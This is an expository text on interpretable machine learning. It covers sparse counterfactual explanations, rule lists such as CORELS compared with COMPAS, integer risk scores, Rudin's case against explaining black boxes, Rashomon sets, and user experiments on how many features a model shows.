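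DiCE reduces the number of changed variables after the search, by undoing small changes. It leaves this number out of the total it minimizes because including it would make the problem non-convex.

Diversity can work against sparsity. If only two variables can each reverse the decision alone, a set of five different counterfactuals may have to include some that change more than one variable. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) reports that a version of DiCE that samples features at random produces less sparse counterfactuals as the user requests more of them.

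Mothilal and colleagues tested the sets on a simulated reader, not on people. The simulated reader guessed the model's output for a new case from the most similar example in the set, and it predicted the model's behaviour near the original case about as accurately as LIME did. As with the simulated users in the LIME experiments, we can learn little from this test about how many changes a person can follow.

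### A hard limit on the number of changes: S-CFE

S-CFE lets the user set a maximum number of changes, m, and looks for a counterfactual that is close to the original, gets the desired label and lies where cases with that label are common. It uses the training data to estimate where these cases are common, for example by fitting a smooth density to them.

Each round of the search first changes all the variables slightly, in the direction that most improves the combination of closeness, label and density. It then moves any impossible value back into its permitted range, keeps the m most important changes and resets every other variable to its original value. Each round therefore ends with at most m changes, whereas an L1 penalty can leave many tiny ones. Because the problem is non-convex, the search may still miss the best counterfactual with m changes.

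The table gives results for neural networks. It uses the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded the data are around a case and around its neighbours. A value near 1 is typical, and Sadiku and colleagues treat values above 1.5 as signs of an outlier. Their method has several versions, which differ in how they measure plausibility.

| Dataset | Method | Features changed | Outlier factor |
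|---|---|---|---|
| Housing, 12 features | S-CFE | 2 | 1.12 to 1.23 |
| Housing, 12 features | DCFE | 6.86 | 1.27 |
| Housing, 12 features | CEM | 2.99 | 1.36 |
| Digits, 784 pixels | S-CFE | 25 | 1.21 to 1.30 |
| Digits, 784 pixels | DCFE | 118 | 1.32 |

DCFE and CEM are earlier methods that also aim for plausibility but use an L1 penalty instead of a hard limit. S-CFE made far fewer changes than DCFE, and its results were slightly more typical. A counterfactual with few changes can therefore be plausible if the search aims for both. The advantage in plausibility is small, however, since all the averages are below 1.5.

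Sadiku and colleagues also tested linear models, for which S-CFE changed only one feature per case. But these features were principal components, each a weighted mixture of the original variables, so changing one generally changes many of those variables. An explanation in terms of house size and location would therefore list many changes. The component changes were also large. On the housing data, S-CFE moved cases an average distance of between 2.51 and 3.06, compared with 1.61 for a competing method that averaged 1.13 changes.

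### The Sparse Explanation Value

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, avoid many strange counterfactuals by allowing each variable only two values, the person's own or a fixed reference value, such as the average for people who got the other decision. The Sparse Explanation Value (SEV) is the smallest number of variables that must switch to change the decision.

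Their example is a model that rates loan applicants as high or low risk from three variables. The applicant rents her home, wants to borrow more than $10,000 and left education after high school. The reference applicant has a mortgage, a loan of $5,000 to $10,000 and a bachelor's degree. Taking each variable's value from one or the other gives 2³ = 8 combinations.

| Housing | Loan | Education | Predicted risk |
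|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | Over $10,000 | High school | High (applicant) |
| Mortgage | Over $10,000 | High school | High |
| Rent | $5,000–10,000 | High school | High |
| Rent | Over $10,000 | Bachelor's | High |
| Mortgage | $5,000–10,000 | High school | Low |
| Rent | $5,000–10,000 | Bachelor's | Low |
| Mortgage | Over $10,000 | Bachelor's | High |
| Mortgage | $5,000–10,000 | Bachelor's | Low (reference) |

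One version, SEV⁻, starts from the applicant and counts the switches needed to reach a low-risk row. No single switch is enough, but switching the loan along with either the housing or the education is, so SEV⁻ is 2 and there are two equally short explanations. The other version, SEV⁺, starts from the reference and counts the switches needed to reach a high-risk row. Switching the loan alone is enough, so SEV⁺ is 1.

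The two versions answer different questions. The large loan is a good one-variable explanation of the refusal, because it alone would make a typical applicant high-risk. But borrowing less is poor advice for this applicant, because she would still be high-risk.

A program can compute either value by trying all single switches, then all pairs, and so on. With 20 variables there are about a million combinations, but only 20 single switches and 190 pairs, so the search is fast when the value is small.

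Sun and colleagues measured both values for models not trained to give short explanations. The table shows the averages for German credit records with 20 features. Boosted trees add up the outputs of many small decision trees.

| Model | Accuracy | SEV⁺ | SEV⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, L1 penalty | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.29 |
| Logistic regression, squared penalty | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.74 |
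| Neural network | 0.76 | 1.04 | 1.58 |
| Boosted trees | 0.75 | 1.10 | 1.58 |

The last three models used up to all 20 features, but switching fewer than two on average was enough to reverse a decision. A model can therefore have decision sparsity without whole-model sparsity. The L1 model still had the lowest SEV⁻, so whole-model sparsity may help keep it low. SEV⁻ can be higher on other data, averaging about 4 for boosted trees on a set of home-equity credit records.

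These numbers depend heavily on the reference. Suppose a linear model rates people with scores above 0 as high-risk, and an applicant differs from the reference in two variables that each add 0.6. If the reference scores −1, switching one variable to the applicant's value gives −0.4, and switching both gives 0.2. SEV⁺ is then 2, while SEV⁻ is 1, because undoing either difference brings the applicant back below 0. If the reference scores −0.5, SEV⁺ is 1 and SEV⁻ is 2. A low value may therefore depend as much on where the reference lies as on how simply the model decides.

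Sun and colleagues also trained models to have low SEVs by adding a penalty whenever no single switch is enough. On income data, a logistic regression with an L1 penalty had an average SEV⁺ of 1.95, with 88% of its coefficients at zero. With the new penalty, none of the coefficients were zero, but the average SEV⁺ fell to 1.00 and accuracy hardly changed. The method shortens explanations by changing the model during training, so it can't help someone who has to explain an existing model.

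Another version leaves out variables that people cannot change. When Sun and colleagues excluded age and gender from explanations of a linear model that predicts reoffending, 34% of the cases had no explanation. Retraining reduced this to 3%, while accuracy fell from 0.68 to 0.65. They warn that such exclusions may hide a model's biases.

Sun and colleagues also compared SEV with DiCE on the same kind of data. For one man who the model predicted would reoffend, DiCE changed his number of juvenile crimes from 1 to 5, which made the prediction favourable. The SEV⁻ explanation reduced his number of earlier crimes from 2 to 1. Both changed a single variable, so counting changes cannot distinguish them. Sun and colleagues call the DiCE result nonsensical. It is nonsensical as advice, but it correctly shows that the model sometimes lowers its estimate of risk when a person has committed more crimes.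 A developer would want to know about this fault, and the more sensible SEV⁻ explanation would not have revealed it.

### Closeness and credibility

The follow-up by Sun and colleagues, also from 2024, addresses the problem of the 15-year credit history. A single reference may be far from the applicant, so switching even one variable can require a huge change. Sun and colleagues therefore divide the people who got the other decision into clusters and compare each applicant with the centre of the nearest cluster. A specialist can check these few references before the system uses them to explain any decisions.

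To make explanations more credible, the program can also keep switching variables until the altered record lies where real cases are common. This always works eventually, because the reference is a typical case, but it requires more changes. For the 21-year-old, the program might have to switch age as well as credit history. The explanation would then describe a more ordinary person, but it would be longer and less useful as advice.

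The trade-off is not always this direct. On three of the seven datasets, the clusters sometimes gave explanations that were both closer and shorter than those from a single reference. Moving the reference slightly away from the decision boundary also shortened some explanations without making them less credible. Here "credible" means that the altered record has a high likelihood under a statistical model of the data. Nobody asked people whether they believed the explanations. According to the follow-up, it is also hard to decide when a record is typical enough to stop.

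### Studies with people

There is little evidence on what people do with counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which only 36 of 127 papers on counterfactuals included any evaluation with users. It also reviews an experiment in which counterfactuals improved people's predictions of what an app would do, but in another, on insulin advice, they did not, and people followed the advice even when it was wrong. *Features of Explainability* (2022) reports that two studies found differences between how well people understood a system and how favorably they viewed it.

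Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, compared closest with plausible counterfactuals in an online game. Players fed aliens leaves from five kinds of plant, and the number of aliens rose or fell according to a hidden rule. The game had 12 rounds, and after every second round players saw which choices would have given a better result. One group of players saw the closest better choice, while the other saw only better choices that appeared in the model's training data. The researchers expected the second group to learn more. They recruited 100 people and analysed data from 74 of them.

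The group that saw the closest choices did better, with significantly more aliens in the last two rounds. But it was no better at naming the plants that mattered. It identified 2.85 of the five correctly on average, compared with 3.21 for the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The groups did not differ in how useful they found the feedback.

This result supports small changes but only partly supports few changes, since "closest" refers to distance. Plausibility was also unlikely to help in this game, because the training data were a sample from all possible combinations of leaves, so a combination in the sample was no more natural than one outside it. Players knew nothing about what aliens usually eat, whereas a loan applicant knows that six-year-olds don't have credit.

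Delaney and colleagues asked people to make counterfactuals themselves. They showed 42 students 50 handwritten digits that a neural network had misclassified, and asked them to edit each image to help the network label it correctly. Half of the students were told to make the smallest possible changes. Their edits were smaller than the other students' but larger than those from three of the four algorithms compared, including Wachter and colleagues' method. People's edited digits also looked more like typical examples of the correct digit.

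In a pilot by Delaney and colleagues, five people edited drawings of objects. When the network had mistaken a helicopter for a mushroom, people added rotor blades, while the algorithms altered a few pixels in ways that were hard to see. Rotor blades cover many pixels but are only one part of a helicopter, and the researchers observe that people tended to make sparse changes to meaningful features like these. The results therefore count more against small pixel changes than against sparsity in meaningful features.

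The task may also have encouraged large edits. The students could not query the network, so anyone who wanted to be sure of correcting its mistake had good reason to draw an unmistakable 5. The experiment also recorded the counterfactuals people produce, which may differ from the ones that help them most.

Neither study varied the number of changes while keeping plausibility and distance the same, but they do show that the best counterfactual depends on the task. The closest counterfactual helped players improve their next choice, while people drew a typical example when they wanted to show what an image should have been.

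### Whether language models can state minimal counterfactuals

Someone who uses a language model can ask it what would have changed its answer. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested how well seven models answer this question, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. The models predicted from two to four facts whether a person had a high income, a house was expensive or a patient had heart disease. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so the researchers could run each model on all of them and find, for any input, the closest one with the opposite prediction. They then asked the model for a counterfactual and tested that counterfactual in a new conversation.

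When the models were not told to keep changes small, their counterfactuals nearly always reversed the prediction but changed the inputs much more than necessary. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, it chose the largest house the task allowed in 46% of cases, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of rooms and floors. On average, the models found the closest counterfactual only 2.9% of the time.

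When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little to alter the decision. On the income task, the share of counterfactuals that worked fell from 97% to 36%. Across all tasks, the models found the closest counterfactual 14.9% of the time, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) studied edits to film reviews and pairs of sentences, using ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with about 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters. Each doubling in size raised the share of edits that reversed the model's own prediction by 12 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues had found no clear link with general ability, but their open models all had at least 27 billion parameters, and they tested whether edits were the smallest possible, which Kalyvas and colleagues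 did not.

Kalyvas and colleagues also asked models to identify the key evidence before editing it. The edits became smaller and more closely matched the words people had marked as important, but they reversed fewer predictions. A short edit that looks sensible can therefore be a worse description of the model. Both studies used models well behind today's best, and newer models may do better.

### Short explanations in law

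In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders that refuse credit to give applicants the specific principal reasons or tell them they can request those reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rule sets no fixed number, but says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, by contrast, limits the key factors that consumers receive with a credit score to four, plus the number of recent credit inquiries if that also lowered the score.

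These reasons are not counterfactuals, because the lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant or how much it would have to change. For example, the interpretation allows a lender to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, and to report the factors with the largest shortfalls. Like SEV, this method compares the applicant with a reference, but the lender doesn't have to check whether correcting those factors would change the decision. In the example with three variables, a lender could truthfully give the size of the loan as a reason, but the applicant might still be high-risk with a smaller loan. The interpretation also forbids lenders to leave out a principal reason, even to make the list easier to read.

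The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice interpreted this right on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's credit inadequate. The Court held that people in this position can demand a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not meet this standard. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see.

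The Court added that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This comes close to accepting counterfactual explanations, but the Court did not ask for the smallest change or limit the number of variables. It also said that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. A counterfactual that changes one variable is concise, but it might not meet that requirement if the score depended on many others.

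## CORELS: making the whole model small

LIME and counterfactual explanations give a short account of one decision and leave the model as complicated as before. The alternative is to make the model itself so small that a person can read all of it. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, did this with rule lists. A rule list is a series of if-then rules in a fixed order. The first rule whose condition is true gives the prediction, and a default prediction covers everyone else. One of their lists predicts whether a defendant will face a new criminal charge within two years:

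1. If the person is 18 to 20 years old and male, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

This is the entire model. Anyone can apply it without a calculator, and the rule that produces a prediction is also the reason for it.

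### A fixed charge for each rule

Most older methods build rule lists and decision trees greedily, by adding whichever condition helps most at each step. They never go back to check whether a different start would have led to a shorter or more accurate model. Angelino and colleagues instead wanted the best list overall. Their algorithm, CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), minimises this total on the training data:

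error rate + λ × number of rules

The error rate is the share of training cases that the list misclassifies, and the default prediction adds no penalty. The penalty is an L0 penalty that counts rules instead of nonzero coefficients.

Suppose λ is 0.01 and a list of three rules misclassifies 34% of the cases, for a total of 0.37. A fourth rule that cuts the error to 33.2% would raise the total to 0.372, so CORELS leaves it out. If the fourth rule cut the error to 32.5%, the total would fall to 0.365, and CORELS would choose the longer list. A rule therefore has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. That is about 62 people in the training set of 6,217 that Angelino and colleagues used for the list above. CORELS can skip any rule that applies to fewer people, because it could not correct enough mistakes.

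The penalty on each rule can lead to a substantial loss of accuracy. If ten more rules would each reduce error by 0.8 percentage points, together they would reduce it by eight points, or 0.08, but add 0.10 in penalties, so CORELS would leave out all ten. A short list works well when a few strong patterns account for most of what is predictable, and badly when the signal is spread over many weak ones.

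CORELS penalizes the number of rules but not the number of conditions in each, so a rule with twelve conditions would add the same penalty as a rule with one. Angelino and colleagues therefore allowed at most two conditions per rule.

### How the search rules out most lists

For the recidivism data, CORELS chose from about 122 candidate conditions, which can form 25 billion lists of up to five rules. CORELS searches these lists by branch and bound, the strategy that Bertsimas and colleagues used for subset selection. It starts with an empty list, adds rules to the end, and discards a partial list once it can prove that no continuation will beat the best list found so far.

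The main bound relies on the order of the rules. Once a rule applies to a person, no later rule can change the prediction, so the mistakes made by the first few rules are permanent. The error rate from those mistakes plus the penalty for the rules gives a minimum total for every list that begins the same way. Suppose the best total so far is 0.35, λ is 0.01, and the first two rules of a new list misclassify 33.5% of all cases. Every list that starts with these rules will have a total of at least 0.355, so CORELS can discard them all. If the two rules misclassify only 32.5%, the minimum is 0.345, but any longer list adds the penalty for at least one more rule, which raises its total to at least 0.355. CORELS then needs to check only the two-rule list itself.

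Another bound comes from people with identical records and different outcomes. If 100 people look the same in the data and 40 of them went on to face a new charge, every possible list will be wrong about at least 40 of them. Adding these unavoidable mistakes to the minimum lets CORELS discard lists much earlier. On the recidivism data, CORELS finished in about a minute on average with this bound. Without it, the runs reached the memory limit after more than two hours and never finished.

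Angelino and colleagues estimated that a laptop would need 36 seconds for this problem. Checking every list of up to five rules would take nine hours, and checking every list of up to ten would take 21 million years. Even with all the bounds, a 1984 computer would have needed about two weeks.

The penalty for each rule affects both how long the list is and how hard the search is. The table gives averages for another dataset, used to predict whether New York police would find a weapon on a person they had stopped and then frisked or searched.

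| Charge per rule (λ) | Rules in the best list | Time to find it | Time to prove it is the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2 | 0.002 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| 0.01 | 3 | 0.008 seconds | 70 seconds |
| 0.0025 | 6 to 10 | 56 seconds | 1,600 seconds |

CORELS spends nearly all its running time proving that the best list it has found is optimal, so an analyst who stops it early will often have the optimal list without knowing it. Angelino and colleagues also found that the lists varied more between training sets when the penalty for each rule was small.

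### What the certificate guarantees

When the search finishes, CORELS has checked or ruled out every list. Its certificate of optimality means that no list built from the same candidate conditions has a lower total on the same training data at the same λ. If the result is disappointing, the analyst knows, as they would not after a greedy search, that no better short list exists and that the remedy must be better data, other conditions or a different kind of model.

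The certificate does not guarantee accuracy on new people. It also depends on choices the analyst made before the search. CORELS does not handle continuous variables directly, so the analyst has to divide ages, for example, into ranges first, and a condition like "under 30" can appear in the list only if someone proposed it. Another list may also have the same total as the best one, or a slightly higher total.

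### Three rules against COMPAS

The news organisation ProPublica had collected records of people in Broward County, Florida, who received a score from COMPAS, the commercial risk tool, in 2013 or 2014. Angelino and colleagues used the 6,907 complete records. Within two years, 46% of these people faced a new charge, so a model that always predicted no new charge would be right 54% of the time.

Angelino and colleagues set λ to 0.005 and ran CORELS ten times, each time training it on nine tenths of the records and testing it on the rest. Seven runs produced the list at the start of this section or a similar one. The other three produced lists with an additional rule for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the researchers treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction of a new charge.

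| Model | Information used | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CORELS | Age, sex, prior offences | 66.5% |
| COMPAS | More than 130 factors | 66.0% |

The difference is about 35 people out of 6,907, and accuracy varied far more than that between test sets. Eight other algorithms, including random forests and support vector machines, also did not differ significantly from CORELS. When Angelino and colleagues removed sex from the data, CORELS found an even simpler list with similar accuracy.

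These results undermine any defence of COMPAS that rests on its accuracy in Broward County. They are weaker evidence about the survey answers COMPAS uses, because nobody in this comparison trained a new model on them. The answers could still contain useful information that the COMPAS formula uses poorly. CORELS also had the advantage of training on the county's own records, while experts had designed COMPAS in advance. Reducing COMPAS's ten-point score to yes or no discards some of the information it provides. All the models were wrong about roughly one person in three, which may be a reason to use none of them.

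Equal accuracy does not show whether either model is fair. Both wrongly predicted a new charge much more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and more often missed white defendants who did face a new charge. The CORELS lists do not use race, and when Angelino and colleagues made conditions that included race available to CORELS in a separate analysis, no optimal list used them. But Black defendants in these data were on average younger and had more recorded crimes (4.4 against 2.6), so rules about age and prior offences affect them more. Angelino and colleagues wrote that it is unclear whether their lists are fair, but that people can debate this more easily when they can see the model.

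Being able to read the whole model does not reveal faults in the records, though. The model predicts new charges, which are not the same as new crimes. If police watch one group more closely, its members will have more prior offences on file and will also face more new charges for the same behaviour. A rule list trained on such records could look accurate for both groups because the test data contain the same distortion.

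### Scores made of small whole numbers

Doctors have long used another kind of small model, in which they add up a few points. The CHADS₂ score for stroke risk gives one point each for congestive heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke or a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. A total of 0 means a risk of 1.9%, and a total of 6 means 18.2%. A panel of experts chose these items and points, but an algorithm can choose them from data by fitting a linear model with few nonzero coefficients, all of them small whole numbers.

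*Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems* (2015) describes one such method, SLIM. It typically restricts the points to whole numbers from −10 to 10 and can cap how many items receive points. It minimises classification mistakes directly. Points of 2, 4 and 6 with a threshold of 6 give the same classifications as points of 1, 2 and 3 with a threshold of 3, so SLIM adds a tiny L1 penalty to select the smaller numbers.

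SLIM gives only a yes or no. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, introduced RiskSLIM, which estimates a probability and lets the user choose a risk threshold later. It fits a logistic regression with whole-number coefficients and a penalty for each nonzero coefficient. If s is the total score, including a constant, the estimated risk is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A score of 0 means a 50% risk, 1 means 73% and 2 means 88%.

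With this formula, analysts can't safely take the common shortcut of fitting an ordinary logistic regression, multiplying all the coefficients until the largest is 5, and then rounding them. Doubling every coefficient keeps the patients in the same order of risk, but it turns a total of 1 into 2, which raises a patient's estimated risk from 73% to 88%.

Ustun and Rudin measured this effect on mammography records of 961 patients, 46% of whom had breast cancer. They allowed at most five features, with points from −5 to 5. In the table, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with cancer scores higher than one without, with ties counted as failures. The calibration error is the average gap between the estimated risk and the actual cancer rate among patients with the same score. Both are averages over held-out patients.

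| Method | Features used | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiskSLIM | 5 | 0.843 | 5.0% |
| Rescale, then round | 5 | 0.846 | 16.2% |
| Give every feature +1 or −1 | 5 | 0.842 | 8.5% |
| Round without rescaling | 3 | 0.832 | 10.5% |

RiskSLIM ranked patients no better than the simplest methods, but its risk estimates were considerably more accurate. This accuracy matters if a doctor reads the score as a probability, but much less if she only wants to know which patients to see first. All the models in the table are small, so we cannot tell from these numbers how much the limit of five features reduces accuracy.

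RiskSLIM also proved that its mammography score was optimal for the training data. It could not always prove optimality within the 20-minute limit. On a set of emails, a 27.8% gap remained between its best score and the bound, although that score still outperformed the alternatives. *FasterRisk* (2022) describes scalability as RiskSLIM's major challenge and offers a faster method that returns a collection of good scores.

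### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, worked on both CORELS and RiskSLIM. Drawing on this kind of work, Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models people can read rather than rely on separate explanations of models they cannot.

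Her central argument is that an explanation that matched the black box on every input could replace it, and any other explanation is wrong for some people. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time misdescribes one decision in ten, and the person reading it doesn't know which.

Even if the two models' predictions agreed perfectly, that would not show that they use the same features. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race had an effect in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replied that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. If the scores depend nonlinearly on age, a linear model may wrongly attribute some of age's effect to race.

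This argument is strongest against surrogates such as LIME's and weaker against counterfactual explanations, which use no surrogate. Rudin objects to those on other grounds. An applicant might get a loan either by paying off debt or by finding a better-paid job, and the useful explanation is the one that gives the change she can make more easily. The lender rarely knows which change is easier, and she may not know until she tries.

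Rudin also gives practical reasons. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to consider it separately, and some may not realise this. With a readable model, they could see what is missing. Long questionnaires also lead to more data-entry errors. If clerks enter each of 130 answers wrongly 1% of the time, and the errors are independent, 73% of forms will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with only three answers.

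Companies, however, have little reason to offer a three-line model, because nobody would pay a licence fee for it. Rudin therefore suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Her milder proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are.

### What small models cost in accuracy

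Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, at least for tables of meaningful features such as age or income. She writes that she has never met a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by reading its models to find errors in the data and correcting them.

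These examples are persuasive, but they come largely from Rudin's own projects and do not show how often a small model falls short. In the German credit records that Sun and colleagues used, logistic regression with an L1 penalty was two percentage points less accurate than the neural network. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on the decision. The gap could be much larger on data with many weak patterns, like the ten rules that CORELS leaves out in the example above. Rudin's milder proposal would help because it would replace a general claim with a comparison for each new system.

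CORELS is harder to apply to text and images. A rule about a single pixel, for example, would mean nothing to a reader, however short the list. Angelino and colleagues say that CORELS is not designed for problems whose features are not interpretable, though it could combine the outputs of other models that recognise parts of an image. Rudin agrees that sparsity in pixels makes no sense and recommends a different constraint. In her main example, a neural network classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training images, such as the head or throat of a typical sparrow, and adding up the similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. But a deep network still computes the similarities, so a person can follow only the last step of the reasoning.

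*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) likewise builds interpretability into language models during training. Such a model may be easier to inspect, but a judge could not read it in a minute, as they could a CORELS rule list.

### Many good models, different reasons

Rudin offers a technical reason why accurate small models might be common. For many datasets, a large number of different models, called the Rashomon set, predict almost equally well. If the set is large and varied, Rudin argues, it probably includes a model that people can read. She presents this as a theory, and even a large set could contain only complicated models.

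*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) defines the Rashomon set as all models whose error plus penalty is within a small tolerance of the best model's total. The tolerance is typically equivalent to 1–3% of accuracy. Suppose the best rule list has a total of 0.35, the penalty is 0.01 per rule and the tolerance is 0.02. The set then includes every list with a total up to 0.37, whether it makes a few more mistakes or has up to two superfluous rules.

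This abundance is also a problem for anyone who wants the reason for a decision. The list that CORELS found without using sex predicts a new charge for people with more than three prior offences, and for people under 25 with two or three. Its accuracy was similar to that of COMPAS, as was the accuracy of the lists that use sex. Yet it disagrees with the list at the start of this section about some defendants:

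| Defendant | List with age, sex and priors | List with age and priors |
|---|---|---|
| Man of 19, no prior offences | New charge | No new charge |
| Woman of 19, two prior offences | No new charge | New charge |

Each list gives a clear and faithful reason for its own prediction. But the man could fairly ask why the court chose the list that counts against him, and the court couldn't justify that choice by accuracy.

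Black boxes have this problem too. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites work in which models with nearly identical accuracy gave the same feature opposite effects, and other work where a counterfactual that was valid for one model failed for an equally good one. With a small model, people can at least see which choice was made. Rudin regards the variety as an advantage, because experts can pick the model that makes most sense to them without losing accuracy. This works when they have good grounds for choosing. But the variety also lets an organisation pick the list that suits its own interests, so the people affected would need to know what the alternatives were.

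*Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) extends CORELS to compute every near-optimal rule list, so that the alternatives can be compared. Most recent work concerns sparse decision trees, which are more general, since a rule list is a tree in which one branch of every test ends immediately. The objective is much the same, with a penalty for each leaf. Hyafil and Rivest proved in 1976 that finding the best tree is NP-hard, but *Largest Rashomon sets of decision trees for robust contextual optimization* (2026) lists many exact methods from the past decade. Some use general integer solvers, and others use dynamic programming, which solves the problem for small groups of cases and reuses the answers in larger trees.

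*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) lists the near-equal trees in order of quality, so a user can stop at any time and still have the best ones. It uses a fast routine for trees with at most two tests in a row. The routine can calculate the error of every such tree without building any of them, using counts of how often features occur together among positive and negative cases. The algorithm in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) does not guarantee finding every tree, but it regularly recovered almost the whole set using orders of magnitude less time and memory.

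Two trees in these sets can apply the same tests in a different order and make the same prediction for every input. *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence* (2026) reduces a tree to the smallest one that makes identical predictions on every possible input. The method creates a small dataset with one row for each leaf of the original tree, then uses a modified optimal-tree solver to find the smallest tree that classifies every completion of those rows correctly. This problem is also NP-hard, but manageable for small trees.

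The trees that still disagree after this step are different models, and *REALITrees* (2026) notes that training error alone cannot distinguish between them. A court or lender with the whole set of good models could check whether they all agree about a particular person. If they do not, the prediction for that person depends on which model somebody happened to choose.

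## Experiments on whether fewer features help people

LIME's explanations, counterfactuals and rule lists are kept short so that people can understand them, but the researchers who introduced them never tested on people whether shorter versions work better than longer ones. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this by asking people to price apartments with the help of a model that used either two features or eight. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people from Mechanical Turk and preregistered each one, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

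### Two features or eight

The apartments were on the Upper West Side of New York, and their average price was about $1.2 million. Participants saw eight facts about each apartment: the numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and total rooms, the floor area, the maintenance fee, the days on the market, and the distances to the subway and to a school. The two-feature model was a linear regression with rounded coefficients:

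price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, this gives $1,015,000, which participants saw as $1.0 million. The eight-feature model kept these three numbers and added a term for each of the other six facts. The two models were almost equally accurate, each explaining 82% of the variance in prices. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose the ordinary apartments in the test so that both models gave the same rounded prediction for each. Everyone therefore saw the same predictions for these apartments, so any difference between groups had to come from how the model looked.

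The first experiment divided 1,250 people into five groups of about 250. One group had no model. The other four saw either the two-feature or the eight-feature model, with its coefficients either visible or hidden. In the hidden versions, arrows showed which features entered the model but not how it used them. After ten practice apartments, each person saw ten ordinary apartments and then two unusual ones. For each apartment, people with a model guessed its prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the real selling price.

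People were much better at guessing the model's prediction when the model had two features, especially if they could see the coefficients. The table shows how much larger each group's average error was than the best group's. The $129,000 gap is a published figure, and the other two are estimates from the published test statistics.

| | Two features | Eight features |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients visible | Best group | $129,000 larger |
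| Coefficients hidden | About $75,000 larger | About $110,000 larger |

When the coefficients were hidden, cutting the features from eight to two reduced the error by only about $33,000. With eight features, people who saw the coefficients guessed slightly worse than people who did not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not predicted this difference and warned that it could be due to chance.

People who could see the eight-feature model could have guessed its predictions well while ignoring six of the features. On the ten ordinary apartments, those six terms together changed the prediction by only about $32,000 on average. But people could not have known this without calculating the six terms.

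### Better guesses did not lead to better prices

On ordinary apartments, the models were more accurate than the participants, so people would have done better by adopting the model's predictions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues expected people with the visible two-feature model to stay closer to its predictions than people with the hidden eight-feature model stayed to theirs. They found no significant difference (p = 0.5, so a gap at least this large would occur about half the time if the two presentations had the same effect). They had chosen the sample size to give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of $50,000, so they could have missed a small effect.

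The accuracy of people's own price estimates hardly differed either. The largest gap between any two of the four groups was about $16,000, or roughly 1% of the average price. All four groups did better on ordinary apartments than the group without a model. People with the visible two-feature model reported a quarter of a point more confidence in its predictions on a five-point scale, but did not follow them more closely.

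The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices divided by ten, in case New York prices had confused participants from elsewhere. The results were much the same, except that the difference in confidence was no longer significant. In both experiments, participants given the visible eight-feature model were the worst at guessing the model's output. They also followed the model least and made the least accurate price estimates, although Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues noticed this only when they looked back at the data.

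The third experiment, with 1,000 people, measured how much the model's predictions changed people's estimates. Participants priced all the apartments before they saw any model, then revised their prices after seeing its predictions. If someone first says $800,000, the model predicts $1.2 million and the person moves to $1.0 million, they have moved halfway to the model's prediction, which gives a "weight of advice" of 0.5. Weight of advice also did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one.

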